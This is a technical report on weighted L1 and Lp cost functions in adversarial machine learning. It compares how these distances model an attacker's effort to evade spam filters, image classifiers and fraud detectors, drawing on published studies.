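# Weighted L1 and Lp cost functions for adversarial changes to a feature vector: choosing, weighting and using them

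## The attacker's cost and the Lp family of distances

Adversarial machine learning studies classifiers that people are actively trying to defeat. In this field, a cost function assigns a non-negative number to every input an attacker might send, representing what the attacker loses by sending it instead of the input they would have preferred. Researchers can use cost functions to measure how well a classifier resists evasion, since a filter that forces an attacker to rewrite the input is better than one that a single trivial edit can defeat. Many cost functions in the literature belong to the weighted Lp family, which combines the changes to individual features according to an exponent p.

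Spam filtering is the usual example. The filter represents each email by a feature vector, a list of numbers such as the count of each word in a vocabulary. It classifies emails as positive, which it flags as malicious, or negative, which it lets pass. The spammer's base instance, written $x^A$, is the email they would send if there were no filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe it as the email with the best sales pitch for the spammer's product. Every edit weakens the pitch, and deleting the product's name presumably weakens it more than deleting most other words. Credit card thieves face the same tradeoff, since forgoing certain purchases makes them harder to catch but also means they steal less.

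Lowd and Meek acknowledge that the setup is idealized. A real attacker may not know which features the filter uses, and may not be able to write an email that produces a chosen vector.

### The weighted Lp cost

For an input x with D features, the weighted Lp cost is

$$A(x) = \left(\sum_{d=1}^{D} c_d\,|x_d - x_d^A|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where $c_d$ is the weight of feature d, the relative cost of changing it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, also allow a weight of zero, for a feature the attacker does not care about, and an infinite weight, for a feature the attacker must leave alone.

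With p = 1, the cost is a weighted sum of the absolute changes. Lowd and Meek call this a linear cost, and a uniform linear cost when every weight is one. With p = 2 and unit weights, it is Euclidean distance. As p grows without bound, the largest change dominates the sum, and the cost approaches the size of that change. This limit, written L∞, is unweighted because the outer power 1/p drives every positive finite weight to one. A weighted L∞ cost must therefore be defined separately, for instance as the largest value of $c_d|x_d - x_d^A|$.

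L0 is the number of features that changed by any amount. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it contains 1/p, but with unit weights the sum inside the brackets approaches this count as p shrinks to zero.

For p of at least 1 and positive finite weights, the cost is a norm of the change. This means that only making no change costs nothing, doubling a change doubles its cost, and making two changes together never costs more than the sum of their separate costs (the triangle inequality). The triangle inequality fails when p is below 1. For example, with p = 1/2 and unit weights, raising either of two word counts by one costs 1, but raising both costs $(1+1)^2 = 4$. L0 is not a norm either, because doubling a change leaves the number of changed features the same.

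### Cost balls

The cost ball of size C is the set of inputs that cost the attacker at most C. With two features and equal weights, it is a diamond with corners on the axes under L1, a disc under L2, and a square with sides parallel to the axes under L∞. With three features, these become an octahedron, a solid sphere and a cube.

The corners matter for later results because their number grows with the dimension D at very different rates for L1 and L∞ balls. An L1 ball has 2D corners, each representing a change to a single feature, while an L∞ ball has $2^D$ corners, each representing a change to every feature. With twenty features, the L1 ball has 40 corners and the L∞ ball has 1,048,576.

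Weights rescale these shapes along each feature's axis. Under L1, the corners on the axis of feature d lie at a distance $C/c_d$ from the base instance, so a heavier weight brings them closer. Under L2, the ball becomes an ellipsoid that reaches $C/\sqrt{c_d}$ along that axis. If a feature has zero weight, the ball is unbounded along its axis.

For p below 1, the ball is a star with its points on the axes and its sides curving inward. It is not convex, so a straight line between two inputs within the attacker's budget may pass through inputs that exceed it. An L0 ball with a budget of k contains every input that differs from the base instance in at most k features, by any amount. It therefore extends infinitely along each axis but excludes even a tiny change to k + 1 features.

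### Comparing changes and budgets across p

Suppose a spammer can delete either three occurrences of one word, a change of (3, 0, 0), or one occurrence each of three different words, a change of (1, 1, 1). With unit weights, the costs are as follows.

| Size of change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The concentrated change and the spread-out change have the same L1 cost. As p increases above 1, the cost of the concentrated change stays the same and the cost of the spread-out change falls. Under L0, the concentrated change has the lower cost.

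These two rows are also the extreme cases of a general rule. For any change v to D features, and any exponents with 1 ≤ p ≤ q, the unweighted norms satisfy

$$\|v\|_q \;\le\; \|v\|_p \;\le\; D^{\,1/p - 1/q}\,\|v\|_q$$

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one feature changes, and the right one when every feature changes by the same amount. So L∞ is never larger than L2, and L2 is never larger than L1, but L1 can be up to $\sqrt{D}$ times L2 and up to D times L∞. Nelson and colleagues give the equivalent result that the largest Lp ball inside an L1 ball of size 1 has size $D^{(1-p)/p}$. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that size is 0.01 under L2 and 0.0001 under L∞.

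A budget chosen for one p means little under another. With 10,000 features, an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker change every word count by one, which has an L1 cost of 10,000. An L1 budget of 1 allows a change of one to only one word count. Rescaling one budget to match the other doesn't help, because the order of two changes by cost can depend on p. Deleting two occurrences of one word, (2, 0, 0), costs less than deleting one occurrence of each of three words, (1, 1, 1), under L1 (2 against 3), but more under L2 (2 against 1.73). Two robustness figures for the same classifier under different p therefore describe resistance to different sets of changes.

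Without weights, the L1 norm of a change is never smaller than its L2 norm, but weights can reverse that order. If a feature has a weight of 1/4 and changes by one unit, the cost is 0.25 under L1 and 0.5 under L2.

### Minimal adversarial cost

A defender usually wants to know the lowest cost at which an attacker can evade the classifier. Lowd and Meek named this the minimal adversarial cost and defined it as the minimum cost over all inputs the classifier passes. Nelson and colleagues replaced the minimum with the greatest lower bound (the infimum). The difference matters when the classifier flags inputs that lie exactly on the boundary. If a feature can take any real value, the base instance has the value 5, and the filter passes only values strictly below 3, then the attacker can evade the filter at a cost of 2.1 or 2.001 but not exactly 2. There is no lowest-cost passing input, but the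 minimal adversarial cost, defined as the infimum, is still 2.

Geometrically, the minimal adversarial cost is the size at which a cost ball growing around the base instance first meets the region of passed inputs. It depends on p because the ball's shape does. For example, a filter on three word counts might pass an email once the counts have fallen by three in total, in any combination. For this same filter, the minimal adversarial cost is 3 under L1, 1.73 under L2, 1 under L∞ and 1 under L0. The best attack also changes. Under L2 and L∞ the spammer should spread the deletions evenly, under L0 they should take all three from one word, and under L1 any split will do.

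### From spam costs to image distances

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an attacker, each with explicit costs and gains. Each change to a feature's value has a cost, and the attacker edits an email only if the sum of these costs is less than the gain from getting it through. The attacker knows everything about the filter, a naive Bayes classifier whose score is a sum of contributions from the individual features. To evade the filter, the attacker seeks the set of changes with the lowest total cost that pushes the score below the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues called the minimum cost camouflage. They showed that finding it is NP-hard, because the 0-1 knapsack problem reduces to it, so they rounded the scores to whole numbers and applied dynamic programming.

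The experiments used three cost functions. In the first, the spammer could only add words, at one unit each. In the second, added words cost 0.1 units per character. In the third, the spammer could replace words with synonyms, at one unit per replacement. A successful evasion was worth 20 units, which allowed about 20 added words or 200 added characters. The first two are L1 costs on the presence or absence of words, with deletions forbidden. The synonym cost counts changed positions, which is closer to L0.

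On a corpus with 481 spam emails, the ordinary filter missed 94 before any tampering. It missed all 481 when the spammer added words, 477 with a per-character cost, and 408 when the spammer used synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues rebuilt the filter to anticipate the attacker, and it then missed 93, 94 and 164, respectively. These figures are close to the best case because the rebuilt filter used the attacker's exact costs and gain.

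When the two sides played the word-adding game repeatedly, no equilibrium emerged. The spammer added words that looked innocent, so the retrained filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words, and they began to look innocent again.

Lowd and Meek called the all-knowing attacker unrealistic. In their version, the attacker learns about the filter by sending it test messages, and the cost is linear. The conference paper *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) kept the weighted L1 cost and widened the range of classifiers to include those for which either the flagged or the passed inputs form a convex set. *Query Strategies* added general Lp costs, first in a preprint later in 2010 and then in the journal version (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012).

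Researchers studying image classifiers used the same distances, but to alter a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. Lp distance was their rough measure of how noticeable a change was. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three versions widely used at the time: L0, the number of altered pixels; L2, which the earliest work on such images used; and L∞, the largest change to any one value.

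The choice of distance matters a good deal for images. Carlini and Wagner fooled one large image classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, with 256 brightness levels, that is an L∞ distance of about 0.004. If all 100,000 values in an image change by that much, the L2 distance is about 1.24, the L1 distance is about 392, and the L0 distance is 100,000, its maximum. Carlini and Wagner add that no distance metric perfectly matches human perception, and they decline to say which is best.

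Dalvi's spammer weighs the cost of editing against the gain, so a larger gain justifies more editing. Later image work often sets a fixed limit on the distance instead, and any change within that limit has no cost. The fast gradient sign method, for example, changes every pixel by the same small amount, chosen in advance to escape notice.

### What makes an attack hard

A classifier can be "hard to attack" in three senses. The minimal adversarial cost, which is the lowest cost of any successful change, may be high. Finding that change may take a lot of computation for an attacker who knows the classifier completely. An attacker without complete knowledge may need many membership queries, each of which reveals only whether the classifier flags a submitted input. Query counts usually concern finding an input whose cost is within some factor of the minimum, since finding an exact minimum may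 not be possible.

A classifier can be strong on one of these measures and weak on another. For example, Dalvi and colleagues' camouflage problem is NP-hard, yet the filter's losses were nearly total. Their algorithm took on average under 5 milliseconds per email for added words and synonyms, and about 500 milliseconds with the per-character cost function.

Lowd and Meek give a case in which finding the lowest-cost input takes many queries but little computation. Suppose a filter on yes-or-no features passes exactly two inputs, and the attacker initially knows only the higher-cost one. Someone who could read the filter's rule would see the lower-cost input immediately. An attacker restricted to queries can find it only by a lucky guess or by a search in which the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

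The opposite happens with a filter that uses a single word count and passes an email once that count has dropped by 1,000. A spammer can find this threshold in about ten queries by binary search, but must then delete the word 1,000 times.

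## Choosing p by what makes a change costly

A defender can choose the exponent p by asking whether a change uses up the attacker's money or working time, weakens the sales pitch, or raises the risk of detection.

### Three questions about the attacker

1. Do the costs of changing different features add up? They do when the attacker pays for every change out of the same money or time. They do not when each feature has its own limit and any change within that limit is free.
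2. Does a change twice as large cost twice as much? Inside the weighted Lp formula, feature d contributes a charge of $c_d|x_d - x_d^A|^p$, so doubling the change multiplies the charge by $2^p$.
3. Does changing one feature make changing another dearer? If not, the total is just the sum of the separate charges.

When the features don't affect one another's prices, the choice is as follows.

| When the change to a feature doubles, its charge | Across features, charges | Cost function |
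|---|---|---|
| stays the same | add up | L0 |
| grows but less than doubles | add up | p between 0 and 1 |
| doubles | add up | L1 |
| quadruples | add up | L2 |
| stays at zero, up to a cap | do not add up | L∞ |

The same rule gives intermediate values of p. If doubling a change multiplies its cost by 1.5, then $2^p = 1.5$ and p is about 0.58.

The formula also takes the pth root of the sum. The root never alters which of two changes costs less, so an attacker looking for the lowest-cost change can ignore it. It matters to an attacker who compares the cost with a gain, as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer does. If the charges grow with the square of the change and come to $400, the L2 cost is 20 but the attacker pays $400, so the defender should leave out the root.

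When the cost function includes the 1/p root, the cost of a second change can depend on the first. Suppose all weights are one and the attacker has already changed one feature by one unit, at a cost of 1. Changing another feature by one unit adds 1 under L1, 0.41 under L2 and nothing under L∞. With p = 1/2, it adds 3. An exponent below 1 can therefore describe an attacker for whom each change makes further changes harder, such as a forger who must keep all the altered fields of an application consistent.

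No choice of p can describe a link between two particular features, such as declared income and declared tax, because the formula has no term for a specific pair. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) left out features that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent. A defender who can't leave them out has to assign costs to combinations of changes directly.

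### What each exponent fits

L0 is suitable when changing a feature has a fixed cost, however large the change. The total depends on what counts as a feature. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change, whereas counting each colour value separately would give three.

L1 fits effort that is proportional to the amount changed. Nelson and colleagues recommend weighted L1 for many security problems because the cost depends on how far a feature moves, and because attackers care about some features more than others. These reasons rule out L0 and equal weights, but not L2, which also depends on the size of each change and can be weighted. L1 is preferable to L2 when the cost of changing each feature is proportional to the size of the change and the total cost is the sum across features.

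L2 penalises large single changes disproportionately. Moving one feature by 10 units adds 100 to the sum of squares, while moving ten features by one unit each adds 10. Prices rarely grow this way, but L2 suits measurement noise. If the errors in a set of readings are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, all changes of equal L2 size are equally likely to arise by chance. If the spreads differ, the same holds when each feature's weight is one over its variance. L2 also suits positions in space, since a point 3 metres east and 4 metres north is 5 metres away whichever way the axes are drawn.

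L∞ is suitable when each feature has its own cap and changing many features at once adds no cost. If the caps differ, dividing each change by its feature's cap puts the changes on a common scale.

Apart from the forger's case, an exponent below 1 could fit bulk discounts. With p = 1/2 and no root taken, four times as many fake followers cost twice as much. But many prices combine a set-up fee with a rate per unit, which no single exponent reproduces. With a fee of $10 and a rate of $1, going from 1 unit to 2 raises the price from $11 to $12, which implies a p of about 0.13. Going from 100 units to 200 raises it from $110 to $210, which implies a p of about 0.93. A simpler model adds an L0 charge for the fee to an L1 charge for the units. An exponent below 1 also makes the cost balls non-convex, which complicates the search for the lowest-cost change.

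### Word counts and sensor readings

For a spammer editing by hand, deleting ten words takes about twice the work of deleting five, and it matters little whether the ten are copies of one word or all different. L1 fits this case because, for whole-number counts, it equals the number of single-word additions and deletions.

The best choice of p can depend on the spammer's tools. Suppose an email contains "free" five times and "offer" and "bonus" once each, and the spammer can get it through by removing either every "free" or both of the other words. If the spammer deletes words by hand, the L1 cost is 5 for removing "free" and 2 for removing the other two. If the spammer uses a find-and-replace command, which removes every copy of a word in one step, L0 is the better model. Removing "free" then costs 1 and removing the other two still costs 2, so removing "free" becomes the lower-cost attack.

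For sensor readings, the choice of p depends on how the operator looks for tampering. Suppose an attacker can raise one of nine temperature readings by 3 degrees, or all nine by 1 degree.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor by 3 degrees | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nine sensors by 1 degree | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

L2 fits if the operator checks whether all the readings together are consistent with independent noise of equal spread, which makes the two changes equally suspicious. L∞ fits if each sensor has its own alarm, set to sound at 2 degrees, because only the first change sets one off. L0 fits if the attacker must climb a fence to reach each sensor, because the effort then depends mainly on the number of sensors.

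### Image pixels and human perception

Changing a pixel in an image file takes almost no effort, so in most image research the main constraint on the attacker is that a person should not notice the change.

Carlini and Wagner used L0, L2 and L∞ largely because earlier researchers had. Early work had used L2, Papernot and colleagues had argued for L0, and Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for L∞. Carlini and Wagner were also testing defensive distillation, a training method whose inventors had claimed it was secure under two of the three distances. Following precedent was common. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used Lp distances between pixels. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the distances matched perception, and the rest gave no justification.

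Goodfellow's (2018) slides, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave a more specific argument for L∞ by comparing pairs of handwritten digits. A 7 and a 9 could be only 3.21 apart under L2, although the largest change to any pixel was 0.996 out of a possible 1. L0, L1 and L2 all put some pairs of different digits closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. A small L∞ cap prevents an attacker from turning one digit into the other, while still allowing changes that are large under the other distances. But Goodfellow acknowledged that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

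L∞ and L2 can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of 12.2. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 1.73. The single-pixel change is therefore 32 times as large as the other under L∞, but only one-seventh as large under L2.

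Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether a small distance guarantees that people see the same thing. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, they asked 399 people to label small images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well. The L0 test used handwritten digits, and the other two tests used photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the share of correct labels.

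| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool a classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Images at a similar L0 distance from their originals, or at exactly the same L2 or L∞ distance, could be easy or hard for people to recognise. Conversely, slightly rotating or shifting a photograph leaves it looking much the same but can change nearly all of its values. In two examples that Sharif and colleagues cite, the L0 distance was at least 3,010 out of a possible 3,072.

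The budgets in this experiment were fairly generous. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 that many later papers use, and Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 budget themselves because they found no accepted limit. They point out that lower budgets might not fool people at all. They also measured whether people mislabelled an image, and a person can notice changes that are much too small to make them mislabel it.

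Sen and colleagues tested that earlier point. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph and stopped when they first noticed a difference. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. In one comparison, two changes to a picture of a cat each altered 288 colour values by equal amounts, so they were the same size under every p. The median participant noticed the change at a strength of 62 when the altered values were scattered over the picture, and at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. No choice of p can explain that gap, because an unweighted Lp distance doesn't depend on where the changes are.

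Of the measures that Sen and colleagues tried, p = 3 fit best, but it left a lot of variation unexplained. Structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns, also failed to match what people noticed. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), a separate experiment, also found Lp distances unsuitable, but it found image-quality measures to be a solid alternative. The evidence against Lp as a model of perception is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

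More recent studies still use L∞ budgets, but some are more careful about what the budget means. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses a limit of 8/255 and also reports LPIPS, a learned measure of the difference between two images. The average was 0.067, close to the 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. Neither paper claims that its changes are imperceptible.

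Tests on people support that caution. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs of faces side by side. They did no better than chance at a limit of 4/255 but picked out the altered image 60.8% of the time at 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attack methods at the same L∞ budget. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one method and only about 30% from each of two others. Because participants had to choose half the images, these figures rank the methods but do not show how often people would notice a change unprompted.

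Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine image classifiers and four datasets. For each p, they set the budget so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its original level. Values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly. They calculated both qualities from the images, without human judges, so the result doesn't contradict Sen and colleagues' p = 3, which is also outside the range they tested.

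A defender can also combine two limits. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept an L1 budget on the total change and added a cap on the change to each colour value. Across 18 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success and reduced the median size of the largest change by 80%. An L1 budget allows an attacker to concentrate the change on a few conspicuous pixels, but the success of these attacks rarely depended on this. The effect of a cap varied more for classifiers hardened by training on attacks.

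For images, L∞ at a standard budget is useful mainly for comparing results with other papers. To claim that people won't notice a change, researchers need to test the change on people.

### Bank transactions and the case for cost

Kireev and colleagues argue that for tabular data, where each column has its own meaning, defenders should measure a change by its cost to the attacker, as early spam research did, rather than by similarity to the original. In their example, a fraud detector uses the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. A fraudster starts with $200 from an Android phone and edits these values until the detector accepts the transaction.

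In fraud detection, it is unclear what an imperceptible edit would be. Changing $200 to $201 might qualify, but it is not obvious whether switching from Android to iPhone would, and L2 and L∞ have no natural meaning for categories. Imperceptibility may also be irrelevant, since a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector instead of $200 has made an obvious change and a more profitable one. But switching phones certainly uses some of the attacker's resources, and a defender can try to estimate how much.

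A new phone has a fixed price, and the fraudster pays for it from the same funds as everything else. Suppose a different type of payment card costs $20, a phone $15 and a new email address $1. Changing all three costs $36, although no single change costs more than $20. A fraudster with $25 can't afford all three, but a separate cap of $25 on each feature would allow them. Kireev and colleagues likewise object to the L∞ limits common in research on decision trees, because such limits cannot represent the total cost of an attack.

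A weighted L0 cost fits changes that have fixed prices which add up, but weighted L1 gives the same result if the defender uses one-hot encoding, which represents each category as a row of zeros with a single one. Switching from Android to iPhone then changes two entries by one each, so a weight of half the phone's price on each entry gives the right total. If the alternatives have different prices, Kireev and colleagues approximate by using the cheapest when training a classifier, so they never overstate the attacker's cost.

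The general cost function is more flexible than any Lp distance because it can assign a higher cost to raising a value than to lowering it, and the cost can depend on the starting value. Some nonlinear costs also become linear when the defender measures the feature on a different scale, which may be more accurate than keeping the original scale and changing p.

Dollar costs can be compared with an attacker's gains to show whether an attack is worth making, which a distance between feature vectors can't do. Kireev and colleagues attacked undefended classifiers using a dataset of about 600,000 transactions and found average profits of roughly $10 to $125 per successful attack, depending on the classifier. These profits rest on the researchers' own estimates of what it would cost to change a card type, email domain or device.

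A defender may not know the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues reply that choosing an Lp budget also requires domain knowledge, and that the defender only needs a lower bound on the costs. A classifier that withstands attackers with those costs also withstands attackers with higher costs. A lower bound suits a defender who wants a guarantee, but one far below the true costs will make a classifier look much weaker than it is.

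### When someone inspects the input

Similarity still matters if an input has to get past more than the classifier. Sen and colleagues describe an inspector who removes suspicious items before they reach the classifier. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a disguised traveller at an airport, who gains little by fooling the face-recognition system if a guard notices the disguise and detains them.

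Kireev and colleagues would subtract the expected loss due to detection from the attacker's gain. If a $2,000 fraud costs $36 to set up and has a 10% chance of being detected and failing, the expected profit is $2,000 − $200 − $36 = $1,764. This works when the attacker can estimate the chance of detection and tolerate some failures. A strict limit is more suitable when a second detector rejects everything beyond a fixed threshold, because inputs past that threshold are worth nothing to the attacker.

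That limit needs a different reference point from the attacker's cost. The cost is measured from the base instance, but an inspector usually hasn't seen the base instance and judges an input by what is normal. If the fraudster's preferred transaction is $2,000, sending it unchanged has zero cost. But if the bank knows the customer usually spends about $150, the same transaction is about $1,850 from normal. The two measures can also use different exponents, such as L1 for the fraudster's expenses and L∞ for a bank that checks each field against its own limit.

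## L1 and edit distance for bag-of-words text

A bag-of-words filter records how often each vocabulary word occurs in an email and ignores word order. For such filters, Nelson and colleagues call L1 "a natural measure of edit distance for email spam". Edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another. Whether L1 matches edit distance depends on which edits the spammer can make and how the filter turns words into numbers.

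### Why L1 counts insertions and deletions

Suppose the base instance contains word d $a_d$ times, and the spammer wants an email that contains it $b_d$ times. The surplus S is the number of word occurrences the spammer must lose, and the missing total M is the number they must gain:

$$S=\sum_d \max(a_d-b_d,\,0),\qquad M=\sum_d \max(b_d-a_d,\,0)$$

Each word's difference falls entirely into one of the two totals, so the unweighted L1 distance is S + M.

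The spammer can reach the target counts in S + M edits by deleting the S surplus words and inserting the M missing ones. Fewer edits are not enough, because the L1 distance starts at S + M and each insertion or deletion changes one count by one, which reduces the distance by at most one. The L1 distance is therefore the minimum number of word insertions and deletions needed to produce some message with the target counts.

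The argument also works with weights. If inserting or deleting word d has weight $c_d$, each edit reduces the weighted L1 distance by at most $c_d$, so this distance still corresponds to the weighted edit distance when essential words have heavier weights.

"Some message" means any message with the right words, in any order, so the spammer can insert a word anywhere. Reaching one particular message may take more edits.

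### Substitutions and word order

A spammer may count overwriting one word with another as one edit, not as a deletion and an insertion. The minimum number of edits is then the larger of S and M. The spammer can reach it by overwriting surplus words with missing ones until one kind runs out, then deleting the remaining surplus words or inserting the remaining missing ones. Fewer edits are not enough, because each edit removes at most one surplus word and adds at most one missing word.

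Computer scientists call this quantity the bag distance. Because M − S is the change in the email's length, the bag distance can be calculated from L1:

$$\max(S,M)=\tfrac12\big(L_1+|M-S|\big)$$

If every edit costs 1, the edit distance equals L1 when the spammer only adds or only deletes words, and half of L1 when the length stays the same. If a substitution instead costs s, with s no greater than 2, the lowest total cost is $|S-M| + s\cdot\min(S,M)$, where S and M are the numbers of words to delete and to add. This equals L1 at s = 2, and the cost stays at L1 for larger s because the spammer would delete and insert words instead of substituting them.

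The table compares three edited versions of "buy cheap pills now". The Levenshtein distance here works on whole words and counts each insertion, deletion or substitution as one.

| Edited message | L1 on word counts | Insertions and deletions | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy pills now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| buy ch3ap pills today | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| now buy cheap pills | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, "cheap" and "now" are surplus and "ch3ap" and "today" are missing, so S and M are both 2. The spammer needs two deletions and two insertions, or two substitutions. In the third row the counts haven't changed, so L1 is 0, but moving "now" to the front takes a deletion and an insertion.

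Reordering words can widen the gap between L1 and edit distance to almost twice the message's word count. The minimum number of word insertions and deletions needed to turn one message into another is their combined length minus twice the length of their longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, possibly with gaps. If a spammer reverses an email of 100 different words, the longest common subsequence is one word, so the edit distance is 198, while L1 is still 0.

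### Where the correspondence breaks down

**Presence or absence.** Many filters record only whether a word occurs. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe such features as typical in spam filtering. For these features, L1 distance is the Hamming distance, the number of features that differ. Lowd and Meek also measure cost this way for yes-or-no features with equal weights. If "free" occurs five times in a message, deleting all five copies takes five edits but gives an L1 distance of only 1 from the original, and deleting four gives a distance of 0.

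Weights can fix this by making the weighted L1 cost equal the number of edits. Adding a word that is absent from the base instance takes one insertion, and removing a word that is present takes one deletion per copy, so each absent word gets a weight of one and each present word gets a weight equal to its count. The defender has to set these weights again for each base instance.

**Words outside the vocabulary.** If the filter has no feature for "ch3ap", replacing "cheap" with "ch3ap" has an L1 cost of 1 instead of 2. The feature vector is the same as if the spammer had deleted the word, although a human can still read it. Lowd and Meek describe their equal-weight cost as fitting a spammer who wants to "add or obfuscate as few words as possible", and here L1 correctly counts the obfuscation as one step. But if the defender later adds "ch3ap" to the vocabulary, the L1 cost of the same edit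 doubles, although the spammer does no more work. A spammer can also insert a thousand unknown words at an L1 cost of zero.

Some filters use length-normalised frequencies, dividing each word count by the length of the email. Adding one new word to a 100-word email gives that word a frequency of 1/101. The other frequencies fall by 1/101 in total, because all frequencies sum to one. The L1 distance between the original and edited emails is 2/101, or about 0.02. For a 1,000-word email, the same edit gives a distance of about 0.002. Pasting a second copy of the 100-word email below the first takes 100 insertions but leaves every frequency the same, so the L1 distance is zero.

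For edits that keep the length at n words, multiplying the normalised L1 distance by n gives the L1 distance on counts. No single multiplier works once the length can vary.

**TF-IDF**, a common weighting scheme, multiplies each word's count by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents. The factor is often the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number containing the word. In a collection of 10,000 emails, it is about 6.9 for a word found in 10 of them and 0.69 for a word found in 5,000. Deleting the rarer word therefore adds ten times as much to the L1 distance, although both deletions take the spammer the same effort. L1 on these features is L1 on counts, weighted by each word's rarity in the collection. Dividing each feature by its factor recovers the counts, unless the filter also rescales each email to a fixed length, which brings back the normalisation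 problem.

**Overlapping character n-grams.** A filter can resist misspellings by counting short strings of characters instead of words. With strings of three characters, "cheap" yields "che", "hea" and "eap", while "ch3ap" yields "ch3", "h3a" and "3ap". Replacing one character removes three features and adds three, so L1 is 6. Changing the first letter instead, to give "sheap", changes L1 by only 2, because only one of the strings contains that letter. (In a whole email, strings that run across the spaces between words would add to both figures.)

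The L1 distance between two texts' counts of strings of length q is the q-gram distance. One character edit disturbs at most q strings on each side, so

$$\text{q-gram distance}\;\le\;2q\times\text{character-level Levenshtein distance}$$

By Ukkonen's q-gram bound, one character edit changes the counts of q-character pieces by at most 2q in total. If an attacker must change a three-character filter's counts by at least 18, they therefore need at least three edits. They may need more, because different strings can have the same counts. For example, "aaba" and "abaa" contain the same two-character pieces, so their q-gram distance is 0 for q = 2, but turning one into the other takes two edits.

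### Swapping a word for an equivalent

Even when L1 counts edits correctly, it may be a poor measure of what the attacker loses. Replacing "money" with "cash" gives an L1 distance of 2, the same as deleting two words, but it barely weakens the sales pitch. Li and Vorobeychik designed a cost function around this kind of swap in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). Their other examples include misspelling "clearance" as "claerance" and, in malicious scripts, copying a file with the Unix command `cat` instead of `cp`.

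For each yes-or-no feature i, they define an equivalence class $F_i$, which contains the feature and its acceptable substitutes. In this report's notation, the cost is

$$A(x)=\sum_i c_i \min_{\substack{j\in F_i\\ x_j\ne x_j^A}} |x_j-x_i^A|$$

The minimum covers only the features in the class that have changed, and a class with no changes adds nothing. Suppose "cheap" and "ch3ap" form a class, and the base instance contains only "cheap". If the spammer swaps one for the other, the term for "cheap" is the difference between its old value, 1, and the new value of "ch3ap", also 1. The term for "ch3ap" is the difference between its old value, 0, and the new value of "cheap", also 0. Both terms are zero, so the swap costs nothing. Deleting "cheap" without a replacement still costs one unit when the weights are equal.

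Swapping a word for a substitute has a cost of 2 under L1, 1 under the Levenshtein distance and in Dalvi and colleagues' synonym experiment, and 0 under the equivalence-based cost. Setting the cost to 0 assumes that substitutes are perfect and that finding them takes no effort. That assumption fits a spammer with an automatic misspelling tool better than a copywriter looking for a synonym that sells equally well.

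Li and Vorobeychik tested the effect of training a filter on fewer features, a standard way to prevent overfitting. They ranked features by how much their frequency differed between malicious and harmless examples and kept only the highest-ranked.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Features available | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
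| Ling-spam email | 1,158 | 289 | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| Internet advertisements | 476 | 119 | 200 | 5 to 200 |

On each dataset, the researchers trained four kinds of classifier (naive Bayes, two support vector machines and a neural network) and repeated the test on five splits of the data. The simulated attacker used an extended version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm to search for a low-cost evasion, with limits on cost and the number of queries. If it found no evasion within the cost limit, it sent the original. For the equivalence-based cost, they grouped words that differed by up to two letters.

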